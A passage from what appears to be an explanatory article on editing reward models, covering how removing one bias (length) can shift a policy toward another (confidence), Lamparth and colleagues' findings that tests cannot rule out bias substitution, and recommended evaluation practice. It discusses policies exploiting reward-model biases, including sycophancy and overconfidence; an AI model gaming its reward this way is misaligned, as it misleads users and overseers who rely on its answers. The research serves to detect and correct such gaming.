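1 × length + 0.5 × confidence.

Both qualities are standardised, and they have a correlation of −0.5 in the starting model's answers because caveats take up space. Assume that they follow a bell-shaped distribution and that β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 1. The best policy then shifts each quality by its own weight plus the correlation times the other quality's weight:

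| Reward | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 |
| Length weight set to zero | 0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |

Under the original reward, the preference for length happens to cancel the preference for confidence. If a developer removes the preference for length, the policy becomes more confident, even though the weight on confidence has not changed. The developer will not be able to predict this change from their list of objectives if confidence is missing from it.

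Tests on existing responses can't reveal the problem either. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward model, edit and test data are compatible with four different outcomes, depending on the starting model. The edit may succeed cleanly, succeed while strengthening another bias, replace one bias with another without improving quality, or overcorrect and make the policy worse. This holds even when the test includes the true quality of every response, which limits what the accuracy gains from RewardExplainer and BiasReducer can establish by themselves.

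The researchers also re-examined a published length correction, using reward models to pick the best of several answers. Across all prompts, the correction reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers. In three of them, this bias was stronger than the original length bias, whether that had favoured or penalised length. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases and found none that reported enough to show that a bias had been removed without another replacing it. Twelve reported that the trained policy improved, but they did not track enough other behaviours to rule out a new bias.

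Under the length penalty, MMLU accuracy stayed the same while accuracy on open-ended questions fell by 15 percentage points. Multiple-choice questions may be poorly suited to detecting this kind of damage, so the stable MMLU scores in the constitution experiments are less reassuring.

When the list of discovered objectives is incomplete, the risk depends on how the developer applies the edit. Subtracting a discovered objective from the original reward leaves the undiscovered ones in place, and any of them may influence the policy more once the subtracted objective no longer offsets it. Training only on the edited list, as in the Obj-Disco patch, avoids this because it gives undiscovered objectives no weight, but it also discards any the developer would want to keep, such as accuracy.

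Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing an edited reward by training a policy on it, or by using it to pick the best of many answers. They suggest using at least two starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. Researchers can also have a judge score the policy on every discovered objective before and after the edit. The test can still rule out substitution only among the behaviours it measures. A new search on the retrained policy, with a different proposer and judge, could help find substitution in other behaviours.
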